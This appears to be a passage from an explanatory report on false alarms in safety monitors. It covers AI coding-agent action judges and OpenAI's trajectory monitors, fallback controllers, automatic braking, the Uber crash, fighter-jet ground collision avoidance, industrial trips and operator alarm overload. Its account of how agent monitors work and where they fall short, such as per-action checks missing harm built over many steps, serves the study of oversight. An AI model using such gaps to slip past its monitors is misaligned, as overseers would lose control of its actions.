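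In a later test, auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while paid testers who saw the same commands as approval requests refused only 13.6%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports these figures but no new false-positive rate, so we can't tell whether the judge has become more accurate since the first test or just blocks more commands.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar judge. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to files and no access to the network, and the judge reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review and the judge refused seven. That is about 1% of the reviewed requests and 0.07% of all actions. Comparing either figure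 with Anthropic's 0.4% requires knowing what each company counted.

The judge also passed 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct refusals rather than false alarms, because Anthropic's test with paid testers suggests that people often approve dangerous commands.

Both judges check one action at a time, but a harmful result can build up over many acceptable steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the agent is crossing a limit set by the user or by safety rules. The monitor can pause the session, and the user can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI calls the first version "deliberately conservative" and has since tuned it to interrupt less often, but reports neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate.

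Slightly more data is available on another OpenAI monitor, which reviews the company's internal coding sessions after the fact. IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own tests. Even if all of these alerts were false, the false-alarm rate would be below one per 10,000 trajectories. The monitor also flagged every problem that employees reported separately, but we can't tell from this how many problems both the monitor and the employees missed.

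## What happens when a false alarm stops or overrides the machine?

Some monitors respond to an alarm by blocking the command, stopping the machine or switching to a fallback controller without waiting for human approval. This may be the only option when an accident is a second away, but it means that a false alarm changes what the machine does. In the artificial pancreas simulations, one learned monitor's false alarms created 227 new hazards by changing insulin doses.

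### Handing control to a fallback

The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. A complex controller, possibly a neural network, normally runs the machine. A decision module switches to a simpler controller when the complex one is about to lead the machine into danger. Engineers verify both the decision module and the simpler controller in advance.

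The hard part is choosing the moment to switch. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes the safe region, which excludes accidents, from a smaller recovery region, from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres a second and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is:

speed² / (2 × braking) = 400 / 14 = 28.6 metres

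At 25 metres from the wall, the car is still in the safe region because it has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The module has to switch at least 28.6 metres from the wall, plus another 2 metres for every tenth of a second it takes to react.

This check doesn't use an anomaly score. It protects the car no matter how strange the complex controller's commands are, provided the model of the brakes is right. An anomaly detector can be an extra trigger for hazards that nobody can express as a boundary, but its alarm has to arrive while the machine is still in the recovery region. The car would travel 20 metres during a delay of about one second, which is the average for the surgical robot's detector.

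*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the term run-time assurance for the whole family of such systems, including those in which the main controller is a person. F3269, a practice for aircraft from the standards organisation ASTM International, has the same structure. It lets designers use a complex function they cannot certify by the usual methods, as long as a trusted monitor and recovery function keep its behaviour within limits.

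The protection fails if one fault disables everything at once. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design does not help if an operating-system crash stops the simple controller or the decision module. The fallback may also be hard to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation, so even the fallback can be a neural network.

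Designers also have to decide when to hand control back. An unlatched system does so as soon as the danger condition clears, which can make it switch back and forth rapidly and wear out the actuators. A latched system keeps the fallback in control until a release condition is met, such as a manual reset. Latching prevents the rapid switching, but each false alarm then interrupts normal control for longer.

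### Where stopping is dangerous

Stopping is not always a safe fallback, even for the water tank. Shutting the inlet prevents an overflow, but at the normal level of 1.2 metres the tank holds 2,400 litres, and customers drawing 8 litres a second would empty it in five minutes.

Hobbs and colleagues note that road vehicles and hovering aircraft can come to rest somewhere safe, whereas an aeroplane may need to fly in circles and a spacecraft to enter a safe orbit. The right fallback can also change from one moment to the next:

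| Machine | What a sudden stop could do | A better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a motorway | The vehicle behind hits it | Slow down gradually and pull onto the hard shoulder |
| Aeroplane in flight | It loses lift and falls | Level the wings and circle at a safe height |
| Surgical robot | An instrument stays rigid in tissue that moves as the patient breathes | Hold position with little force while the surgeon withdraws it |
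| Chemical reactor during a restart | Cooling stops while the ingredients are still reacting | Shut off the feed and keep the cooling running |

At the chemical plant, one false stop can also lead to another. Each false stop forces a restart, during which temperatures and flows change quickly. A detector trained on steady operation is most likely to raise a false alarm then, because the readings look least like its training data.

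### When an alarm is worth acting on

Let p be the precision, the probability that an alarm is true. Acting on a true alarm averts a loss L, and acting on a false one costs C. On average, acting on an alarm gains p × L and costs (1 − p) × C, so the monitor should intervene if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Equivalently, the precision has to exceed C / (C + L). C is low for lift doors, for example. Hobbs and colleagues observe that people can tolerate false alarms because they can usually take the stairs, while failing to detect someone in the doorway is much worse.

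Suppose the loss is 10,000 times the cost of a false intervention. An alarm is then worth acting on if its precision is above about 0.01%. For the controller that issues ten commands a second, one of them unsafe every 1,000 hours, a detector with a 99% detection rate gives these results:

| False-positive rate per command | False alarms in 1,000 hours | Cost of acting on them | Average loss averted | Better choice |
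|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36,000 | 36,000 C | 9,900 C | Ignore the alarms |
| 0.01% | 3,600 | 3,600 C | 9,900 C | Act on the alarms |

The break-even false-positive rate is about 0.03%. Even at 0.01%, acting on the alarms causes 3.6 needless stops an hour. Lowering the false-positive rate usually lowers the detection rate too, but at 0.01%, acting on them is still better under the rule as long as the detector catches more than 36% of unsafe commands.

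The result depends on whether we count interventions or flagged commands. If the 36,000 false alarms came in bursts of 100 and each burst caused one stop, there would be only 360 needless stops. Acting on the alarms would then be the better choice even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

L also includes only the loss that the intervention prevents, which may be much less than the total loss from the accident. The best rules for the artificial pancreas prevented only 54% of hazards, which would roughly halve L.

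Even when the overall precision is high enough to justify acting on alarms, some groups of alarms may not be worth acting on. Suppose 3,000 of the 3,600 false alarms have scores just above the threshold, and only 1% of unsafe commands fall in that range. Acting on those alarms causes 3,000 C of losses and averts 100 C. The owner should raise the threshold, even though acting on all the alarms is better than ignoring them all.

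### Braking for nothing

Automatic emergency braking gives some idea of what C includes. A car or truck uses cameras and radar to predict a collision and brakes if the driver does not. Because the system responds to a predicted collision rather than to a learned anomaly detector, its record shows the consequences of false interventions but not how often an anomaly detector would cause them.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, has been investigating false braking in certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a November 2026 article for truckers, the agency had 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle, and some trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Truckers have told regulators about systems that braked for the shadow of an overpass or for a guardrail on a bend. We can't calculate a rate from the complaints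 because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

NHTSA adopted a braking standard for cars and light trucks in May 2024. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and brake for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 62 miles an hour must start braking about four times as far from an obstacle as one at 30. At that distance, the sensors have less evidence that the obstacle is real.

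NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. There are about 270 million cars and light trucks on American roads, so the standard would prevent about one injury a year for every 11,000 vehicles. If stronger braking caused one extra false activation per vehicle per year, there would be about 11,000 extra false activations for each injury prevented. Most would only startle people, but if one in 11,000 caused an injury, the reduction in injuries would disappear.

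*NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026) describes the standard's two tests for false activation. The car must not brake sharply when it drives over a steel plate in the road or passes between two parked cars. These tests rule out two known causes of false braking, but they cannot establish how often a car brakes falsely. To be 95% confident that a car does so no more than once per 100,000 miles, a tester would need about 300,000 miles without a false activation.

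The main carmakers' association challenged the automatic emergency braking standard in court in January 2025, and the case is on hold. The association said the rule would "endlessly" frustrate drivers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA makes the proposal final.

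### One second of held-back braking

A designer who worries about false braking can make the car wait before it brakes. Uber did this in its self-driving test cars, one of which struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The trigger was again a predicted collision, not a learned anomaly detector.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's records:

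| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | 45 to 44 | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | 43 | The software predicted a collision and held back emergency braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
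| 0.02 | 39 | The operator began to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. By the time it predicted the collision, avoiding her required braking harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared.

Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the pause, the software could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. She had been looking down, where her phone was streaming a television show. After the pause, the car still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if braking could prevent the crash entirely.

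The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began. Uber's software also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. A rough estimate from the recorded speeds is that immediate braking within that limit would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to between 30 and 35. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, the same estimate gives an impact speed of a little over 20 miles an hour. Both the pause and the braking limit therefore contributed to the impact speed.

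The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber had also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference, which removed another layer of protection.

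Uber later removed the pause and reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. This is weak evidence that the pause was unnecessary, because it comes from Uber's own tests, which were run on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, down from a previous limit of 45.

Uber also changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. If the simulation is right, better tracking would have made the choice between braking for false alarms and braking too late much easier.

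### Waiting until the last safe moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter also waits before intervening, but only while a recovery is still possible. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up. It compares this path with a map of the terrain plus a safety buffer, and if the two meet, it flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. Auto GCAS relies on a map and a model of the aircraft, not on a learned anomaly detector, so it too is evidence only about the harm from false interventions.

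The designers had to define a needless recovery. They used a measure called time available, which is how long the recovery can be delayed before the aircraft would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds available would not be needless, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

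This delay improves precision without a better sensor. Most pilots in a steep dive intend to pull up, and nearly all of them will have done so before the last 1.5 seconds. The rest are mostly unconscious or have misjudged the danger. Uber's pause could have filtered out false alarms in a similar way, but by the time it began, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit.

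Hobbs and colleagues describe a recovery in May 2016, less than two years after Auto GCAS entered service. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. At that rate, an aircraft falls about 1,400 feet in 1.5 seconds. His instructor shouted at him three times to recover before the system pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

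The US Air Force credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving more than ten pilots. That figure reflects only true alarms, and the designers were more concerned about false ones. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions.

The first requirement is necessary because an automatic recovery can itself cause a crash. If the navigation system failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so Auto GCAS does not act when it detects a fault in a system it depends on. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety buffer for low flying, or turn the system off.

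Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, so a false alarm can lead them to lose all the protection it would have given them afterwards. During development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. Test pilots trusted the system more when they knew it was 98% reliable, but that figure does not separate missed collisions from needless recoveries.

### How industry limits false shutdowns

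For decades, process plants have specified false interventions as well as missed ones. For example, a plant might have a system that automatically shuts off the feed to a reactor if the pressure gets too high. Engineers call this shutdown a trip, and they call it a spurious trip if the pressure was normal. The trigger is a fixed limit on a measurement rather than a learned anomaly detector.

IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, requires a target for each kind of error. For example, a safety function at integrity level 2 may fail on between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of the occasions when it should act. The specification must also state the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips.

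Engineers can improve both rates by using several sensors. Suppose each pressure sensor develops a hidden fault that would prevent a trip once in 100 years on average, and a fault that causes a spurious trip once in 20 years. Technicians test the sensors every year, repairs take three days, and one fault in ten affects all the sensors together. With these invented figures, the standard approximations give:

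| Rule for tripping | Share of real emergencies missed | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 200 | 20 years |
| Either of two sensors | 1 in 1,900 | 11 years |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in 105 | 200 years |
| Any two of three sensors | 1 in 1,700 | 196 years |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree is much better on both measures than using one sensor, but only because most faults affect one sensor at a time. Three detectors trained on the same recordings may all raise a false alarm at the same glare or unfamiliar floor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly warns that copies of a learned component can share a design fault, and favours combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

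Learned detectors and residual tests raise false alarms far more often than an industrial trip would be allowed to:

| System | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|
| Industrial trip with a limit of one spurious trip in ten years | 87,600 hours |
| Cumulative-sum test on one SWaT water tank | 2.8 hours |
| Robot detector with a 5% rate per 30-second rollout | 10 minutes |
| Gupta and colleagues' runway classifier, at a 1% rate per image | 4 seconds |
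| ACTI, at a 5% rate per step and ten steps a second | 2 seconds |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detectors. Some of their false alarms would merge into single incidents, and they are meant to find faults that no pressure limit would reveal. The trip's task is also easier, because it monitors one quantity whose limit is well outside the normal range. But the SWaT test would still raise about 31,000 false alarms in ten years, when only one is allowed. Setting a conformal threshold for a ten-year target would require about ten years of normal recordings. On these figures, none of the detectors in the table is ready to shut down a plant by itself.

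### Responses milder than a stop

A milder response reduces the loss from each false alarm, so it can be worthwhile at a much lower precision. Suppose slowing down causes one hundredth of the loss C that stopping causes, and averts half the loss from an unsafe command. For the controller with ten commands a second and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, whose alarms did not justify stopping, slowing down at every alarm would lose 360 C in 1,000 hours and avert a loss of about 4,950 C.

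The taxiing aircraft responds this way, slowing slightly at each flagged image. At a false-positive rate of 1%, false alarms would slow it by only 0.15 metres per second each minute, from a speed of 5 metres per second, even if it never sped up again. The benefit was also modest, as the earlier results showed.

Another approach limits the controller's authority. Hobbs and colleagues describe active set invariance filters, which choose the safe command closest to the one the controller requested. If the controller requests 30 degrees of steering and 22 is the most that keeps the car on the road, the car steers 22 degrees. This avoids the jolt of switching controllers. But the filter needs a model of which commands are safe, and an anomaly score alone can't provide this because it indicates that a command is unusual without identifying a better one.

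Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a gradual transfer of control in a driving simulator. Their system, RAIL, combines three warning signs, each scored from 0 to 1. They are a mismatch between planned and actual steering, a short time to collision, and readings from the lidar (a laser range sensor) that look unlike normal data. The last is an ordinary anomaly score. With r for each score and w for its weight, the total risk is:

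risk = 1 − (1 − w₁r₁) × (1 − w₂r₂) × (1 − w₃r₃)

The weights are 0.3 for steering, 0.4 for time to collision and 0.3 for lidar. Scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 give a risk of 1 − 0.94 × 0.64 × 0.97, or 0.42. Above 0.3, RAIL mixes the controller's command with a safer one:

final command = (1 − α) × controller's command + α × safer command

The safer command's share, α, grows with the risk. When α is 0.25, a controller command of 0.4 and a safer command of 0 combine to steer the car by 0.3. Because of how the warning signs are weighted, an extreme steering or lidar score can't raise the risk above 0.3 on its own.

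Wasif and colleagues removed parts of RAIL one at a time:

| Version | Share of drives completed safely | Safety violations per drive | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85% | 0.75 | 22.8 |
| No penalty for intervening | 74% | 0.72 | 16.6 |
| No time to collision | 67% | 1.02 | 22.5 |
| No lidar anomaly score | 83% | 0.77 | 23.3 |

RAIL learns from experience how to intervene, and loses a little reward each time it changes a command. Without that penalty, it intervened too much, and the car was 27% slower and completed fewer drives, while safety violations fell by only 4%. The anomaly score made little difference in ordinary driving, but removing the time to collision, a physical measure of danger, made the car clearly less safe.

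When researchers tampered with the steering and acceleration, a person had to take over in 37% of drives with RAIL, compared with 74% with the best earlier method that learns from human drivers. The researchers did not compare RAIL with an otherwise identical system that simply stops, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from intervening gradually.

A monitor can also wait for a second signal before it acts. The second stage of Claude Code's judge does this, which removes most false alarms but causes more misses. A shell command can wait for a second check, but a moving machine has limited time for one. The car heading for the wall at 20 metres a second must start braking fully by the time it is 28.6 metres away. If an alarm comes at 40 metres, there are 0.57 seconds for another check. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared during the check would extend this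 to 0.83 seconds, and a false alarm would slow the car by less than 2 metres a second.

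## What happens when a false alarm goes to a human operator?

Many monitors send their alarms to a human operator, who decides whether to intervene. A false alarm then leaves the machine running but takes some of the operator's time, and repeated false alarms change how the operator treats later alarms.

### How many alarms one person can handle

Process plants have struggled with this problem for decades. Their owners mostly take their limits from the American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. The guide's fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

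The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises the alarm-rate limits from earlier editions. An operator console should produce about one alarm every ten minutes in steady running, and no more than ten in any ten minutes during an upset. The first limit is based on the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the measurement start to recover. Above ten alarms in ten minutes, the plant is in an alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

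These limits are closer to rules of thumb than to experimental results. *Alarm management by numbers*, an article from the control-system supplier Emerson, says they are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents. It gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term.

Many plants are nowhere near the limits. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) sets EEMUA's recommendations beside typical figures from industry:

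| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) reported more encouraging results from a survey of 37 consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants. In normal operation, about a third met the limit of one alarm per ten minutes, and another quarter had between one and two. About two in five were still above the manageable range, even before the addition of an anomaly detector.

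The best-known example of alarm overload is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The official investigation found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the displays gave no overview of the process that the operators could have used to work this out. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from the British safety regulator, lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes, along with poor maintenance and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

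Milford Haven is evidence about alarm overload, not specifically about false alarms. Many alarms during an upset correctly indicate an abnormal condition, but an operator who receives one every few seconds cannot use them. False alarms from a detector take up the operator's limited time too.

### How many controllers one operator can supervise

The number of machines that one operator can supervise is roughly:

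machines = alarms she can handle per hour × mean time between false alarms in hours

The formula ignores true alarms, which are rare by comparison, and assumes that she has no other alarms to deal with. At one alarm every ten minutes, she can handle six an hour. The table also gives the result for half that load:

| Detector | Mean time between false alarms | Machines per operator, six alarms an hour | Machines per operator, three alarms an hour |
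|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative-sum test on one SWaT water tank | 2.8 hours | 17 | 8 |
| Industrial process limited to three false alarms a day | 8 hours | 48 | 24 |
| Robot detector, 5% per 30-second rollout | 10 minutes | 1 | 0 |
| Robot detector, 0.1% per 30-second rollout | 8.3 hours | 50 | 25 |
| ACTI, 5% per step at ten steps a second | 2 seconds | 0 | 0 |

If every step that ACTI flagged were a separate alarm, one machine would need 300 operators. Merging consecutive flags would greatly reduce that number. By contrast, a robot detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate looks practical if the owner has enough successful rollouts to calibrate it.

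The half-load column is the more realistic one because alarms do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly ten minutes, an operator who receives six an hour has no slack, and her backlog keeps growing. With u for the share of her time that alarms take up and T for the handling time, the average wait before she starts on an alarm is:

wait = u × T / (2 × (1 − u))

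At three alarms an hour, u is 0.5 and the average wait is 5 minutes. At 4.8 an hour, u is 0.8 and the wait is 20 minutes. The stuck level sensor on the two-metre tank raised an alarm about 15 minutes before the tank would have overflowed. An operator receiving three alarms an hour would usually reach that alarm in time, but one receiving 4.8 often would not.

The operator may need less than ten minutes for a false alarm, since there is nothing to correct. If dismissing one took her two minutes, she could supervise five times as many machines. But false alarms on different machines can share a cause. When a dip in the power supply disturbs 25 robots at once, she receives 25 alarms within a minute, far above the limit for an upset, even if the daily average is well within bounds.

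### Compliance and reliance

An operator can depend on a detector by acting when it raises an alarm, which is called compliance, and by doing other work while it is silent, which is called reliance. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed dangers only reliance. If a detector raises many false alarms but never misses a danger, the sensible response is to check its alarms carefully and ignore the process the rest of the time.

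*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published in a journal in 2007) tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in half of the 30-second trials.

The researchers divided the students into four groups of eight. One group had no help, and one had an aid that spoke an alert at every failure and at no other time. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of 80 trials. One of these aids caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told the students in these two groups which kind of error to expect. They later excluded one student in the last group for unusually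 poor tracking.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in 80 trials | none | 40 | 72 | 8 |
| Share of alerts that were true | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time after a true alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

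The last row gives a standard measure of sensitivity, on which guessing scores zero. For a person who leans towards neither answer, a score of 3.03 means being right about 94% of the time, and 2.04 means about 85%. Students with the false-alarm aid therefore did worse than students with no aid, even though their aid never missed a failure.

Compliance fell as expected. After a true alert, these students took four times as long to respond as those with the perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted 35% of the false alarms. Students whose aid missed failures were much better at correcting it, accepting its silence in only 5% of the cases where it was wrong.

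False alarms clearly disrupted the joystick task, which in theory they should not have affected. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only before any failure or alert, when students with the false-alarm aid had no reason to look at the gauge. The average error in this group was 243, compared with 182 for the aid with misses and between 98 and 131 for the other two groups. The difference between the two faulty aids could easily be chance, so the case that false alarms are worse than misses rests on the gauge task.

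Dixon and colleagues suggest several explanations. False alarms are more noticeable than misses, so they may damage trust in the aid as a whole. The group also heard 72 alerts instead of 8, and sudden sounds are distracting whether or not the alert is correct. The students may instead have looked at the gauge in advance to prepare for the next alert. That would be reasonable when an alert comes in nine trials out of ten, and it would not mean they feared a miss.

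An earlier experiment supports the last two explanations as much as the first. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people who flew a simulated drone with aids that were perfect or 60% reliable. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the participants' eyes towards the system gauges and away from their other tasks. The experiment contained too few errors of each kind for firm conclusions.

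### When an aid is worse than none

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled 35 comparisons from 20 studies and found that people performed better with more reliable aids. The break-even point was about 70% reliability, below which people did worse with an aid than without one. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley) later compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two more reliable aids improved people's judgements and the 60% aid did not, which fits the earlier estimate.

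The 70% figure does not apply directly to the detectors that monitor controllers. The figure refers to reliability in the sense of accuracy, which can exceed 99% when dangers are rare, even if almost every alarm is false.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-Centred Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes this argument about cars, using a calculation rather than an experiment. If one approach to another vehicle in 1,000 is dangerous, and a warning system catches 99.9% of the dangerous approaches but also flags 6% of the harmless ones, only about one warning in 60 will be true. The paper recommends choosing the warning threshold with this proportion in mind, because drivers learn from the warnings they hear and never see the detection rate.

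In contrast, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes experiments in which student pilots did a tracking task while a display warned them of nearby aircraft. As false alarms became more common, pilots complied less with the warnings but performed better on the tracking task. Overall results were better with four false alarms per miss, while aids that tended to miss conflicts hurt performance.

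The two sets of findings may be compatible. Four false alarms per miss is a milder imbalance than 32 false alarms and no misses. A pilot can also check a traffic warning against her display, whereas Dixon and colleagues deliberately made their gauge difficult. False alarms probably do the least damage when the operator can dismiss them quickly.

### From the laboratory to the control room

These experiments are a weak guide to plant or fleet supervision. In the gauge experiment, a failure occurred every minute on average, and a green or red screen showed the student within seconds whether she was right. A plant operator may wait months for a real emergency and may never learn whether an alarm she dismissed was justified. She also knows her plant, works with colleagues and has more to lose than a small bonus.

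It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. Training and a familiar process should make false alarms easier to recognise. But the aid that slowed students fourfold had a precision of 56%, far better than most detectors would achieve with rare dangers. The experiment doesn't show what people do when 999 in 1,000 alarms are false, though it would be optimistic to expect more compliance.

In a setting closer to everyday work, software agents ask people to approve their commands, and these requests are much like alarms that are nearly always false. The paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, as people would learn to do after many false alarms.

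### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

Government agencies have started to treat false alarms as a safety problem. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners of critical infrastructure who want to add machine learning, language models or software agents to their plants. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it jointly with partner agencies in the US and six other countries.

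The guidance lists alarm errors among the main risks. They can cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents, and they distract operators and add to their mental load, which can lead to further mistakes. In the terms of the experiments, an owner has to worry about too much reliance as well as too little compliance. The guidance warns that operators who depend too much on an AI system can overlook whatever it misses and lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

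CISA and its partners recommend anomaly detection and safe operating bounds for each device. They also ask operators to understand how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives. For example, if a generator develops a serious fault once every two years and its detector raises one false alarm a month, the operator should expect 24 false alarms for each real fault.

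This is good advice, but the guidance sets no numerical limit on false alarms. In its worked example, a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead sets numerical targets for downtime (down 25%), maintenance costs (down 15%) and network traffic (at most 80% of capacity). It requires only that false alarms be rare, come with context and not tire the operator. An engineer could not test a detector against that requirement, but could use a few months of operating records to check a limit such as one false alarm a week per operator.

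The guidance also suggests that, as a plant gains experience, its safety thresholds can move from fixed setpoints towards anomaly detection of more complicated faults. Given the false-alarm rates measured so far, an owner would do better to keep the setpoints and add anomaly detection alongside them. Elsewhere, the agencies advise against active control by AI without a person involved and warn that when an AI system directly influences a process, problems can escalate before operators notice.

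All of this is voluntary. The document creates no legal duties and does not override existing ones.

### Supervising cars from a distance

An automated vehicle's operator may be in another building. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which two monitors on the vehicle watch its perception software and a remote control centre watches the fleet.

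The first monitor compares the objects detected by different neural networks, such as one that uses a camera and one that uses lidar. It checks only a zone around the car, whose size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance, and raises an alarm if the networks' outputs for an object in that zone differ by more than a set tolerance. Without this restriction, differences over distant or irrelevant objects would cause constant alarms.

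The second is an anomaly detector that flags scenes unlike the training data. Its alarm is supposed to switch the car to simpler perception software that fits basic shapes to the lidar measurements, with a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian. The alarm can also stop the car.

After an alarm, the vehicle first tries to deal with the problem itself, by ignoring an inconsistent network, switching software or stopping. It alerts the control centre only when it cannot resolve the problem, and responsibility for control and safety then passes to the remote operator. She sees live camera images and lidar measurements, the objects each network has reported, and a heat map of the parts of the image that look abnormal. She can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the vehicle remotely or send someone to it. The vehicle takes back control only after she confirms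 the problem is over.

Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately on a Volkswagen in a car park. In one scene, they attached a poster of a car to a box. The camera network reported a truck, the lidar network reported no vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop. The monitor could detect the mismatch but couldn't identify which network was right, because two networks can't form a majority when they differ. In the other scene, a person lay on the road and the anomaly detector stopped the car. After the researchers retrained the software on recordings of that scene, the detector no longer raised an alarm, which is an improvement only if the car's ordinary software then avoids the person.

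The researchers present this as a demonstration and did not test the switch to simpler software. They also report no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot calculate how many cars one operator could supervise. The anomaly detector could create a lot of work for the operator because it is designed to also flag familiar things that behave unusually, such as a cyclist riding on one wheel. Each false alarm that ends in a handover leaves a car waiting for the operator. At the half-load rate in the example above, the car would wait five minutes on average, possibly in a traffic lane.

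### Reducing the burden

The simplest remedy is to remove alarms that give the operator no new information. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends starting with the few alarms that repeat most often. Some of these switch on and off rapidly because a measurement hovers around its limit. Adding a short delay, or a gap between the levels that start and end the alarm, often stops this. Engineers can estimate the benefit in advance by replaying the past year's alarms with the changes applied.

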